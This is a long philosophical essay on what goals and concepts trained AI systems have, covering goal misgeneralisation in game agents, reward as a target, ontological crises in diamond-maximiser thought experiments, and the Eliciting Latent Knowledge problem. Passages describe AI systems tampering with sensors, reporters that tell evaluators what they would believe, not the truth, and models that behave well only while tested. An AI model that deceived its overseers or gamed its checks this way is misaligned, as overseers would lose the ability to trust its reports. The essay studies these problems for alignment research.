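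Others deny that a causal history of any kind is enough. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that grounding is something organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them. On this view, simple creatures can do this without representing anything, and language only coordinates with a connection that already exists. The argument challenges the uranium example, because someone who has never seen uranium has still picked up stones and handled metal, and can use these experiences to understand what others say about it. A model that learns only from text has no such experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit in their post that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. But this difference shows only that a text-only model can't learn about uranium in quite the way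 people do. Showing that its states can't be about uranium at all would take a further argument.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different worry about what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave understanding aside. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, thinks grounding and understanding are connected and that both come in degrees. On his account, language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, which together amount to an elementary understanding of what they write. Even if Lyre is wrong, grounding has a more modest use, since it would let us say that a state inside a model is mistaken and look for the mistake.

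Landau and Keren suggest that this would require researchers to identify which internal states carry the content, how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and which other parts of the system use them. The Othello experiments provide much of this evidence for one small network and one game. A large language model does many tasks with the same weights, and Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to ask what one of its states represents without first specifying a task.

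Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that networks have a training history alien to us, so their states may represent features of the world for which people have no concept. Even in Othello, the first researchers looked for a representation of discs as black or white, while the network represented them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

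## Which goal a trained game agent has learned

By Butlin's criterion, a network that learns a video game from delayed rewards has a goal. Even if that goal is whatever earned the rewards, it may be unclear what the goal is, because sometimes several things earn them together. Researchers have trained agents on games where this happens, then separated those things to see which one the agents pursued.

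### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only way to earn points was to touch the coin, which gave 10 points and ended the level. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the network on levels where the coin could be anywhere within the character's reach. The network still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

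Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that kept dying or getting stuck on the new levels would instead have lost its abilities.

The agent still picked up many coins, because a coin often lies on the way to the end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these figures come from tests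 without it.

Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline, an agent that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline did, so seeing the coin may have affected its behavior somewhat.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and more variety helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to reach coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always near the upper right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

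### One training record, several goals

Whenever the CoinRun agent completed a training level, it reached the coin, reached the end and got 10 points. When it failed, it did none of these. "Reach the coin", "reach the end" and "get the reward" therefore fit the training record equally well, just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" fitted the history of Fodor's imaginary frogs. The advantage of a video game is that researchers can move the coin or retrain the agent from scratch on different levels.

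Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever matching goal is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. In another of their games, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers put in twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

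### Whether the agent is mistaken

If the designer's intention determines the goal, the CoinRun agent is for collecting coins and does its job badly, like the accountant's adding machine. This gives us a standard for judging the agent but no way to predict what it will do. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. They call this misgeneralisation only if somebody meant the agent to collect lines. A designer who wanted it to seek yellow things would call the same behaviour a success.

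If behaviour in new situations determines the goal, the agent has a different goal from the one its designers wanted, and it isn't mistaken about anything when it passes the coin. But researchers have to choose the new situations, and each one rules out only some of the alternatives. Moving the coin didn't show whether the agent was trying to go right or to reach the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

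The CoinRun agent seems to have a goal other than the coin, rather than a false belief about where the coin is, if it makes sense to divide such a simple network into beliefs and desires at all. One could object that behaviour outside the training conditions is a poor guide to what an agent is after. On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at pellets in a laboratory is still looking for food, and perhaps the agent likewise wants the coin but falsely believes that coins are always at the right-hand end. But the agent jumped against the wall with the coin in view. By Michael Smith's rough test, a belief should give way when perception contradicts it, and whatever kept the agent at the wall did not. The network that Langosco and colleagues used had no memory, so it couldn't learn from having reached the end and found nothing. Still, the coin was on the screen, and an agent that wanted it could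 have turned round.

Looking inside the agent complicates this verdict. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going.

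The critic therefore favoured the wall, the actor favoured moving right, and neither favoured the coin. The critic's high estimate at a wall without a coin is a mistake, because the critic is meant to predict reward and none is coming. The actor isn't meant to predict anything, so we can say that the critic is wrong about the reward and that the actor has a different goal, without giving a single verdict on the whole agent.

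### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The remaining possibility is that the agent's goal is the reward itself. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this confuses what changes an agent with what the agent wants. His argument covers the type of training Langosco and colleagues used, in which rewards change the network's weights to make it more likely to choose certain actions in certain situations.

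Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the robot's network that led it to recognise trash and pick it up. If nothing in the network was about the button at the time, the press doesn't strengthen an interest in the button. The robot might later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it. It could have a reason not to, since pressing the button could change it so that it stopped clearing up trash.

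To make the claim testable, Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. He accepts that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. But it selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. If the only red object in training is the one the agent has to reach, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

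In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that reward and task rarely coincide so exactly. Suppose people sometimes reward an answer that looks finished but isn't. An agent that aims at the reward will then score slightly higher than one that aims at finishing, so continued training should favour the agent that aims at the reward. Christiano therefore thinks an agent will plausibly learn to want the task instead of the reward only if the two match perfectly in practice, which he calls "an extremely strong condition". Steven Byrnes answers that other features of training could outweigh a small difference in reward. He adds that if an agent already cares about the task and understands its own situation, it might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

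CoinRun supports Turner to the extent that training on a reward for coins produced an agent that runs past coins. It provides little evidence about Christiano's argument, which concerns systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world. The network had no such understanding, and its simpler goal never reduced its reward in training. Turner also admits that he had not analysed what happens when a language model goes through reinforcement learning. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, so it may start with a disposition to think about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

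*Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs Success Metrics* distinguishes the state of affairs that an agent steers towards from the measure that shapes the agent through feedback. Once training ends, an agent such as the CoinRun player still steers towards a target state, but reward no longer shapes it. People keep learning while they pursue their goals, so what rewards them now may change what they want later.

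### Agent or device

Other researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device model is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent model consists of a goal and the assumption that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. If we give the two kinds of model equal chances at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

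*P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]*

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules. The calculation is closely related to the description-length test for purposes, because one way to compute the averages is to give shorter descriptions more weight.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent model gave its path a probability of e^(−11.31) and the device model e^(−18.16), so the path was about 940 times as probable under the agent model. When the triangle just turned each time it met a wall, the device model's "turn right at a wall" predicted the path better than a desire to avoid walls. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and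 "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new setting but the agent model still explains it better than the device model. They checked the definition on artificial paths through a maze. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had less than 7%. The definition therefore separates a wrong goal from a loss of ability, at least in a small maze. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

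In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The ice on the floor sends the mouse the way it chose 75% of the time and the opposite way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

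*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70*

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.30. If the ice then changes and sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, the chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left. If it does, this is evidence that it previously went right to get the cheese.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. A thermostat and its designers together are an agent, since the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that most trained networks aren't agents, because their weights no longer change after training, but that the training processes that produce them are.

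Under Kenton's test, the finished CoinRun network has no goal of its own, so it is neither mistaken nor differently motivated. The training process does adapt, as it did when the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the levels. Butlin, by contrast, counts the trained player as an agent because its behaviour came from the right kind of learning. Kenton's test works well for identifying what a whole training set-up is aimed at, but it is less useful to someone who has only the finished network and wants to predict where it will go next, since the network runs to the right whether or not we call that a goal.

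### Two goals that separate when the coin moves

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score for each possible goal. They describe a goal by a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. They then model a system that pursues this goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the actual system's behaviour than chance does, using the degree of competence that fits best. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

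We can use the method on a very small version of CoinRun. Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor can go left or right. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent goes right 90% of the time. One utility function gives a point for reaching the coin, and the other gives a point for reaching the right-hand end. The score for each is:

*ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)*

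Here *q* is how often the agent does what that utility favours. In training, *q* is 0.9 for both, so both score:

*0.693 − 0.095 − 0.230 = 0.368*

Now suppose that the coin is equally often at either end, while the agent still goes right 90% of the time. For the right-hand end, *q* remains 0.9. For the coin, it falls to 0.5, because the agent gets 90% of the coins on the right but only 10% of those on the left. The score for the coin is then zero:

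| Position of the coin | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, as in training | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Left in 2% of levels | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Left in half of the levels | 0 | 0.37 |
| Always left | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Moving a few coins barely changes the score, because it is an average over the situations the agent meets. In the last row, the coin still has a positive score even though the agent now misses 90% of the coins. This is because an agent that reliably avoids something is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it, and the measure does not distinguish between them. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, which would change the last figure for the coin to −0.37.

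The method can't score "get the reward" higher than every goal that concerns the coin. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate event, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate event as for the outcome, provided we consider every possible utility function over each. In CoinRun, the agent's moves affect the reward only through the coin. To find out whether an agent cares about reward itself, researchers would have to give it another way of getting reward, so that it faces the choice in Turner's definition.

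Sometimes a policy scores higher for a goal that nobody rewarded. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a grid and examined the best policy for reaching it. Because this policy always went to the nearest part of the target, it scored higher for a narrower goal than for the real one. The scores also depend on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative.

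### Goals in language models

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by giving the model a goal and measuring how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it. Success at a task mostly shows what a model can do, so they compare the model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. For example, a model might measure objects accurately when that is the whole task, but carelessly when it needs the measurements for a larger task. Any resulting shortfall on the larger task counts against its goal-directedness. Across four main tasks, they found that most models were not fully goal-directed. They tested models from early 2025, so the finding may not hold for later ones.

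A low score on this measure doesn't show why the model didn't do its best. It might pursue the assigned goal only weakly, or it might pursue a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour, as running to the right usually led to collecting coins. To tell which, researchers would again need situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

Such situations may be harder to arrange for a capable language model than for a game player. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may still behave helpfully because that serves its goal. The CoinRun agent could not tell that it was being tested, but a model that can tell might go for the coin only during tests. The paper argues that successful behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems improve, so it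 also examines internal representations. It describes the current evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their score to a network's internal states, which might reveal goals that don't depend on the researcher's choice of outcomes. But internal states can be misleading, since anyone who looked only at the CoinRun critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent wanted to stop at the wall. To show that an internal state guides behaviour, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network's record of the board.

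## What a goal means after an agent's model of the world changes

CoinRun's designers could only reward the behaviour they wanted and hope that the agent learned the right goal. Even if programmers could instead write a goal directly into an agent and define every word of it, they would have to define it in terms of some model of the world, and a capable agent may later replace that model with a better one.

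### Diamond without carbon atoms

Alignment researchers often discuss an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a convenient target because chemists can define it exactly as carbon atoms in a regular lattice, each bonded to four others. *Ontology identification* also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals like itself, to avoid other difficulties.

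Suppose the agent's first model contains carbon atoms as basic objects, and its goal is to maximise the number of them in diamond lattices. The agent then discovers nuclear physics, and later replaces particles with fields. Nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon", so the agent must decide which of the new descriptions, if any, means what the old one meant. The kinds of thing a model contains are its ontology, and this situation is called an ontological crisis.

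Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. The first is that the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks might consist of something else. The second is that even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know how to find it in the agent's model, especially if the agent learned that model itself.

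### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by giving the agent a goal that concerns only its own sensor readings, which remain the same kind of thing whatever model it uses. He rejects this because builders care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal is to get certain readings may tamper with whatever produces them. A diamond maximiser with such a goal might achieve it with a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera.

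De Blanc prefers to translate the goal. He represents each model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. An action changes the state, perhaps with some randomness, and each state makes certain sensor readings more or less likely. If a map φ matches each state *s* of the new model to a state of the old one, and the utility function *U* gives a value to every old state, the translated utility function is:

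*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = *U*(φ(*s*))

A new state therefore has the same value as its old counterpart. The map must depend only on how the two models work, not on the names of their states.

For a small example, suppose that the old model has two states, graphite and diamond. Squeezing the sample always produces diamond, and heating it always produces graphite. The new model has three arrangements of particles:

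| Present state | After squeezing | After heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Squeezing always leads to state 3, so state 3 must be diamond. Heating leads to state 1 or 2, so both must be graphite. If diamond was worth 1 and graphite 0, state 3 is now worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. This reasoning finds a map using the same simulation condition that a compiler proof uses to check one.

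Real models rarely match so neatly, so de Blanc lets φ give probabilities and has a computer search for the pair of maps, one in each direction, with the smallest total mismatch. To measure the mismatch, he translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. He does the same in the opposite direction and also compares the predicted sensor readings.

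He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent's goal stayed the same, since it valued only the right-hand end.

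Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares, the same map would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the middle square a value of 0.496. The agent would go to the fourth square if it could, but it would also treat the middle square as about half as good, although nobody had specified that.

### When two maps fit equally well

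Sometimes the structure of the models can't settle the question even approximately. Suppose that the sample is in a sealed box with one button, which turns graphite into diamond and diamond into graphite. In the new model, the button turns state A into state B and B into A. The sensors read the same in every case. There are two perfect maps:

| | State A means | State B means | State worth having |
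|---|---|---|---|
| First map | Diamond | Graphite | A |
| Second map | Graphite | Diamond | B |

Both maps preserve every transition, but they give the agent opposite goals. Averaging them doesn't help, because a map that made each state half diamond and half graphite would predict the button's effect worse than either original. De Blanc's search would end up at one of the two maps, depending on its random starting point.

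A sensor that lit up for diamond in the old model and for state B in the new one would break the tie, as would another action that affected the two states differently. Like McCarthy's long cryptogram, a richer model allows fewer rival readings. But de Blanc admits that his method is too slow for large models, where a unique answer is most likely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis, argues that researchers have wrongly treated all such cases as one problem. Changes in how finely a model divides the world, as in the corridor, are only one category, and other categories need other methods.

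In a discussion of Nate Soares's essay *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, Rob Bensinger (2023) imagines an AI that tries to create lots of watery-looking stuff, then learns that this could be either ordinary water or heavy water. The hydrogen in ordinary water is mostly protium, while heavy water contains deuterium, which has an extra neutron. One part of the AI might favour ordinary water and another part heavy water, so that the AI keeps undoing its own work. It might reflect and decide that it had wanted heavy water all along. Or it might put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water.

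De Blanc's map would probably match both kinds to the old state "water" and value them equally. This is a sensible default, but it gives the agent no way to discover that the distinction matters. A person who wanted water to drink would care which kind they got, because drinking only heavy water is eventually harmful.

Bensinger thinks it may not matter whether we say that an AI which switches to heavy water has changed its goal or has learned what its goal was about. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour after the switch, but not before it. An AI that thinks it might be wrong about its goal has a reason to wait for more information and avoid irreversible steps, while one that is merely about to acquire a new goal does not.

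### Values that depend on our own models

The translation problem also arises between people and machines. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values concern latent variables, things we infer but don't directly observe. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, though they will never find out.

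An AI that learns only from people's judgements can miss this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict the results, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, just as a premodern thinker would have had no way to rank a proposal for genetic engineering.

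An AI meant to satisfy people's values, not just their estimates of whether those values are satisfied, faces a problem when a value refers to something that doesn't exist. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. They want ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are, but this value makes sense only within a model that is wrong about what exists. An AI that uses the person's model will make bad predictions, while a better model may not include the thing the person values.

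De Blanc's method would still produce a map in this case, because it selects the map with the smallest mismatch, even if that mismatch is large. An AI might then pursue whatever in its model behaved most like a happy ghost. A usable method would also need to detect when nothing corresponds closely enough. What to do next may depend on the person. Someone who left food out for a grandmother's ghost might, after learning that there are no ghosts, want to honour her memory in another way or simply stop.

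Wentworth doesn't think most human concepts are like this. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. He uses the term "the pointers problem" for the question of which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a model.

### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

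If we can't find diamond in an AI's model, we might train the AI to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), asked how to train a system to report what it knows, however learning has arranged that knowledge inside it. A LessWrong summary, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, and the model could contain information about the tampering even though the screen wouldn't show it.

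Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and engineers add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on 1,000 scenes that people have labelled. The resulting reporter could be a direct translator, which finds the part of the model that tracks the diamond and translates that part's state into words, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

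If people labelled every scene correctly, both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000, so training favours neither. Their answers differ only when a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture. The translator then says the diamond is gone, while the simulator says it is still there. Labelling harder scenes can make training favour the simulator. If the picture fooled people in ten of the 1,000 scenes, the translator scores 990 and the simulator still scores 1,000.

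In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both results. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer to which the agent assigns the highest probability. A weather program that assigns sunshine a 70% probability answers honestly if it predicts sunshine, even if the day turns out cloudy. Unlike truthfulness, honesty is always possible, but developers usually can't reward it directly because they can't see the probabilities the program assigns.

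One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. Every agent that performs optimally under such an evaluator, in all the conditions it meets, will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Another theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training, it *may* produce one that simulates the evaluator.

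This second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it applies only if nothing else in the training favours one reporter over the other. CoinRun agents came to run right partly because that goal was easier to learn. Translation might similarly be easier to learn than simulation, since the model already contains the answer and the translator doesn't have to work out what a person would think. But it might be harder if the model's concepts are very unlike ours and it already represents people well.

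Another way round the theorem is to use evidence from inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), which shares its main title with the report, looks for patterns in a network's activity that track the truth even when its output doesn't. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues that found such patterns without labels. The same ambiguity can arise here, because a pattern that matches the truth in every scene people can check also matches what people would say about those scenes. To tell the two apart, researchers need some cases where they know the truth but a typical person would get it wrong.

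*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and in deployment asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could teach the model that better evaluators are harder to fool. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might answer as if for a very careful person instead of giving the true answer.

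Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They do this deliberately to set the ontology problem aside, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned something with no counterpart in the agent's model. Christiano thinks much can be done without solving this problem. In a talk that Gerlach announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano proposed to argue that eliciting knowledge only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows or how to describe it, would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. Whether a diamond is still in its vault is a straightforward case in this sense, but whether a planned society would be happy probably isn't.

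### Concepts that different models would share

The ontology problem would be much less serious if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth has long argued that they do, because some summaries of the world, called natural abstractions, are useful to almost anyone who has to predict it. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

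Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy *mediation*, which means that once we know its value, observing one part doesn't help us predict the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work out its value.

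The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately satisfies both. Anyone can estimate it from a small region of the gas, and once they know it, the exact motions of the molecules there reveal almost nothing about the motions of distant molecules. This is encouraging for one of de Blanc's examples, in which an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature switches from classical to quantum physics. If its new model explains why separate regions of the gas are equally warm, something in that model must determine the temperature.

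Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use the complete state of the first region as his variable, which is clumsy but allowed. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if she can work it out from that region alone. The same is true of the second region. Redundancy is also sufficient. Bob's variable has to explain the connection between the regions, so it must contain anything that can be worked out from each region on its own.

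The result still approximately holds when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The second batch almost always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias also determines which side was more common, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. An agent that thinks in terms of bias can therefore understand almost exactly what another agent means by "mostly heads".

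Diamond looks like a good candidate too. Either half of a stone shows whether it is diamond, and knowing this explains most of what the halves have in common. A model based on fields would have to contain that information somehow if it predicted that the second half would be as hard as the first. But the theorem guarantees only that a function exists, and that function could be as complicated as the maps used to find algorithms in untrained networks. Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have the hard task of discovering which words go with which variables. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of things, and nobody has shown that happiness or fairness is one.

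The theorem also doesn't determine which kind of water an agent that wanted water should make once it learns about heavy water. If Alice and Bob observe two halves of a glass of liquid but can't weigh them, "water" may satisfy both conditions, and Bob, who knows about deuterium, can translate it as "either ordinary or heavy water". If they can weigh the halves, "water" no longer satisfies mediation, because a heavy first half makes a heavy second half more likely even when we know that both are water. The natural variable is now the kind of water. The theorem does explain what the old concept covered and why a better-informed agent would replace it.

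As evidence that minds converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into things a word is likely to mean. But babies share a biology as well as a world, so how they learn words is better evidence about human concepts than about a future AI's. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh's finding that neural networks become more alike as they improve, although Gröger's corrections have since weakened it.

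### Keeping the goal tied to a sample

A causal theory of reference suggests a different way to preserve the goal. The programmers could put a diamond in front of the agent and tell it to make more of *that*, instead of defining diamond. If the goal stays attached to the sample, as Kripke thought names stay attached to their bearers, it survives any change in the agent's model because the sample doesn't change. Each new theory would then be a better account of what the agent was already trying to make.

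This handles the move from atoms to fields well. It also gives the agent in the sealed box a reason to investigate which state the original sample was in, whereas de Blanc's search would pick one at random. But the agent still needs a rule for which similarities matter, because "more of that" could also mean more things that are transparent, hard or expensive. Even if the programmers specify the material, the sample doesn't show whether to count a diamond made entirely of the heavier isotope that makes up about 1% of the carbon in natural diamond.

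In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever raise a more basic difficulty by arguing that how words get their meanings is contingent. English names refer through causal chains partly because English speakers treat the origin of a name as decisive and let experts correct them. Speakers do this because names help them collect information about distant things they know only imperfectly. If they had ignored a name's history and cared only about the descriptions they associated with it, its reference would have depended on those descriptions.

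An agent's goal will therefore not follow the original sample unless the agent is built to defer to the sample and treat its own description as a guess. An agent that computes its utility from the states of its first model defers to its description instead. The causal theory is best understood as a plan for designing agents, and its success would depend on whether the design survived training.

### Contents that people lack

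All these proposals aim to match an AI's concepts with ours. Cappelen and Dever think there may sometimes be no human concept to match. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather reports, crime figures and traffic data, and finds the crucial factor, which is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. It might be an unnamed disease, or it might be a cause that doesn't fit any human category, such as "disease" or "violence".

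In this example, people know that the AI is sorting things into groups. An AI that makes maps and keeps improving its own methods could be harder to follow. It might eventually combine distance, time and politics in an arrangement that nobody would recognise as a map. Even an honest direct translator would then have no human concept to translate the arrangement into.

One objection is that we have no reason to call a pattern content if we can never translate it. Cappelen and Dever accept that there must be some limit on what counts as content. They imagine someone claiming that a pet rock says it is snowing through the position of its quartz crystals. This claim fails because nothing about the crystals could explain why the rock is right in some conditions and wrong in others. The AI that studies lifespans is different because it uses its groupings to predict who will die, and those predictions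 can be wrong.

They suggest two ways of coping. *Bridging* means finding a human concept that plays a similar role, even if its meaning differs. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, but a listener who takes it as "I am in pain" will understand well enough for most purposes. *Integration* means acquiring the new concept. People could stipulate that "gloobish" means "has whatever feature makes the AI's red light flash", but they would learn no more from this than from the light. To acquire the concept, they would have to use the word for the feature itself and learn to think about it, perhaps by working with the AI for a long time.

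Bridging may be enough for a doctor who only wants to know which patients to treat, but it is riskier for someone deciding whether to approve a plan. If an AI reports that a plan will make the world more gloobish, people who know only about the red light can't tell whether they want that. They can ask how the plan will affect things they already care about, such as how long people live, but the answer will leave out whatever the new concept captures that the old ones don't.

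## Whose purpose a language model's words report

A language model can state a goal in plain English, so we don't face the translation problem that arose with the diamond maximiser. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a tax form and it writes "I want to help you". We understand the sentence, but it is less clear who, if anyone, wants to help.

### Four possible owners

The purpose might belong to the company that developed the chatbot. A telephone recording that tells callers they are important works this way, since nobody supposes that the recording cares. Or the purpose might belong to the trained network, to the character that the network portrays, or to nobody. Each answer leads us to expect different evidence:

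| Owner | What "I want to help you" would report | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the company built the chatbot to do | The company's intentions explain the sentence, and nothing in the chatbot works towards helping |
| Network | An aim the network has whichever character it is writing | The same tendency shows up in very different characters |
| Character | An aim of the assistant the network portrays | The tendency disappears when the network writes as someone else |
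| Nobody | Nothing | The words have no connection with what the system goes on to do |

Some of these can be true at the same time. For example, a hotel may want its guests to feel welcome, and its receptionist may want the same thing.

The distinction between network and character comes from how developers make chatbots. A network first learns to continue all kinds of text. Anthropic, an AI company, gives the example of a story where Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the network has to model what both of them want, much as an author would. According to *The persona selection model*, a summary of the company's account, later training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant, and users then interact with something like a character in a story. The summary leaves open whether there is any source of agency outside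 that character.

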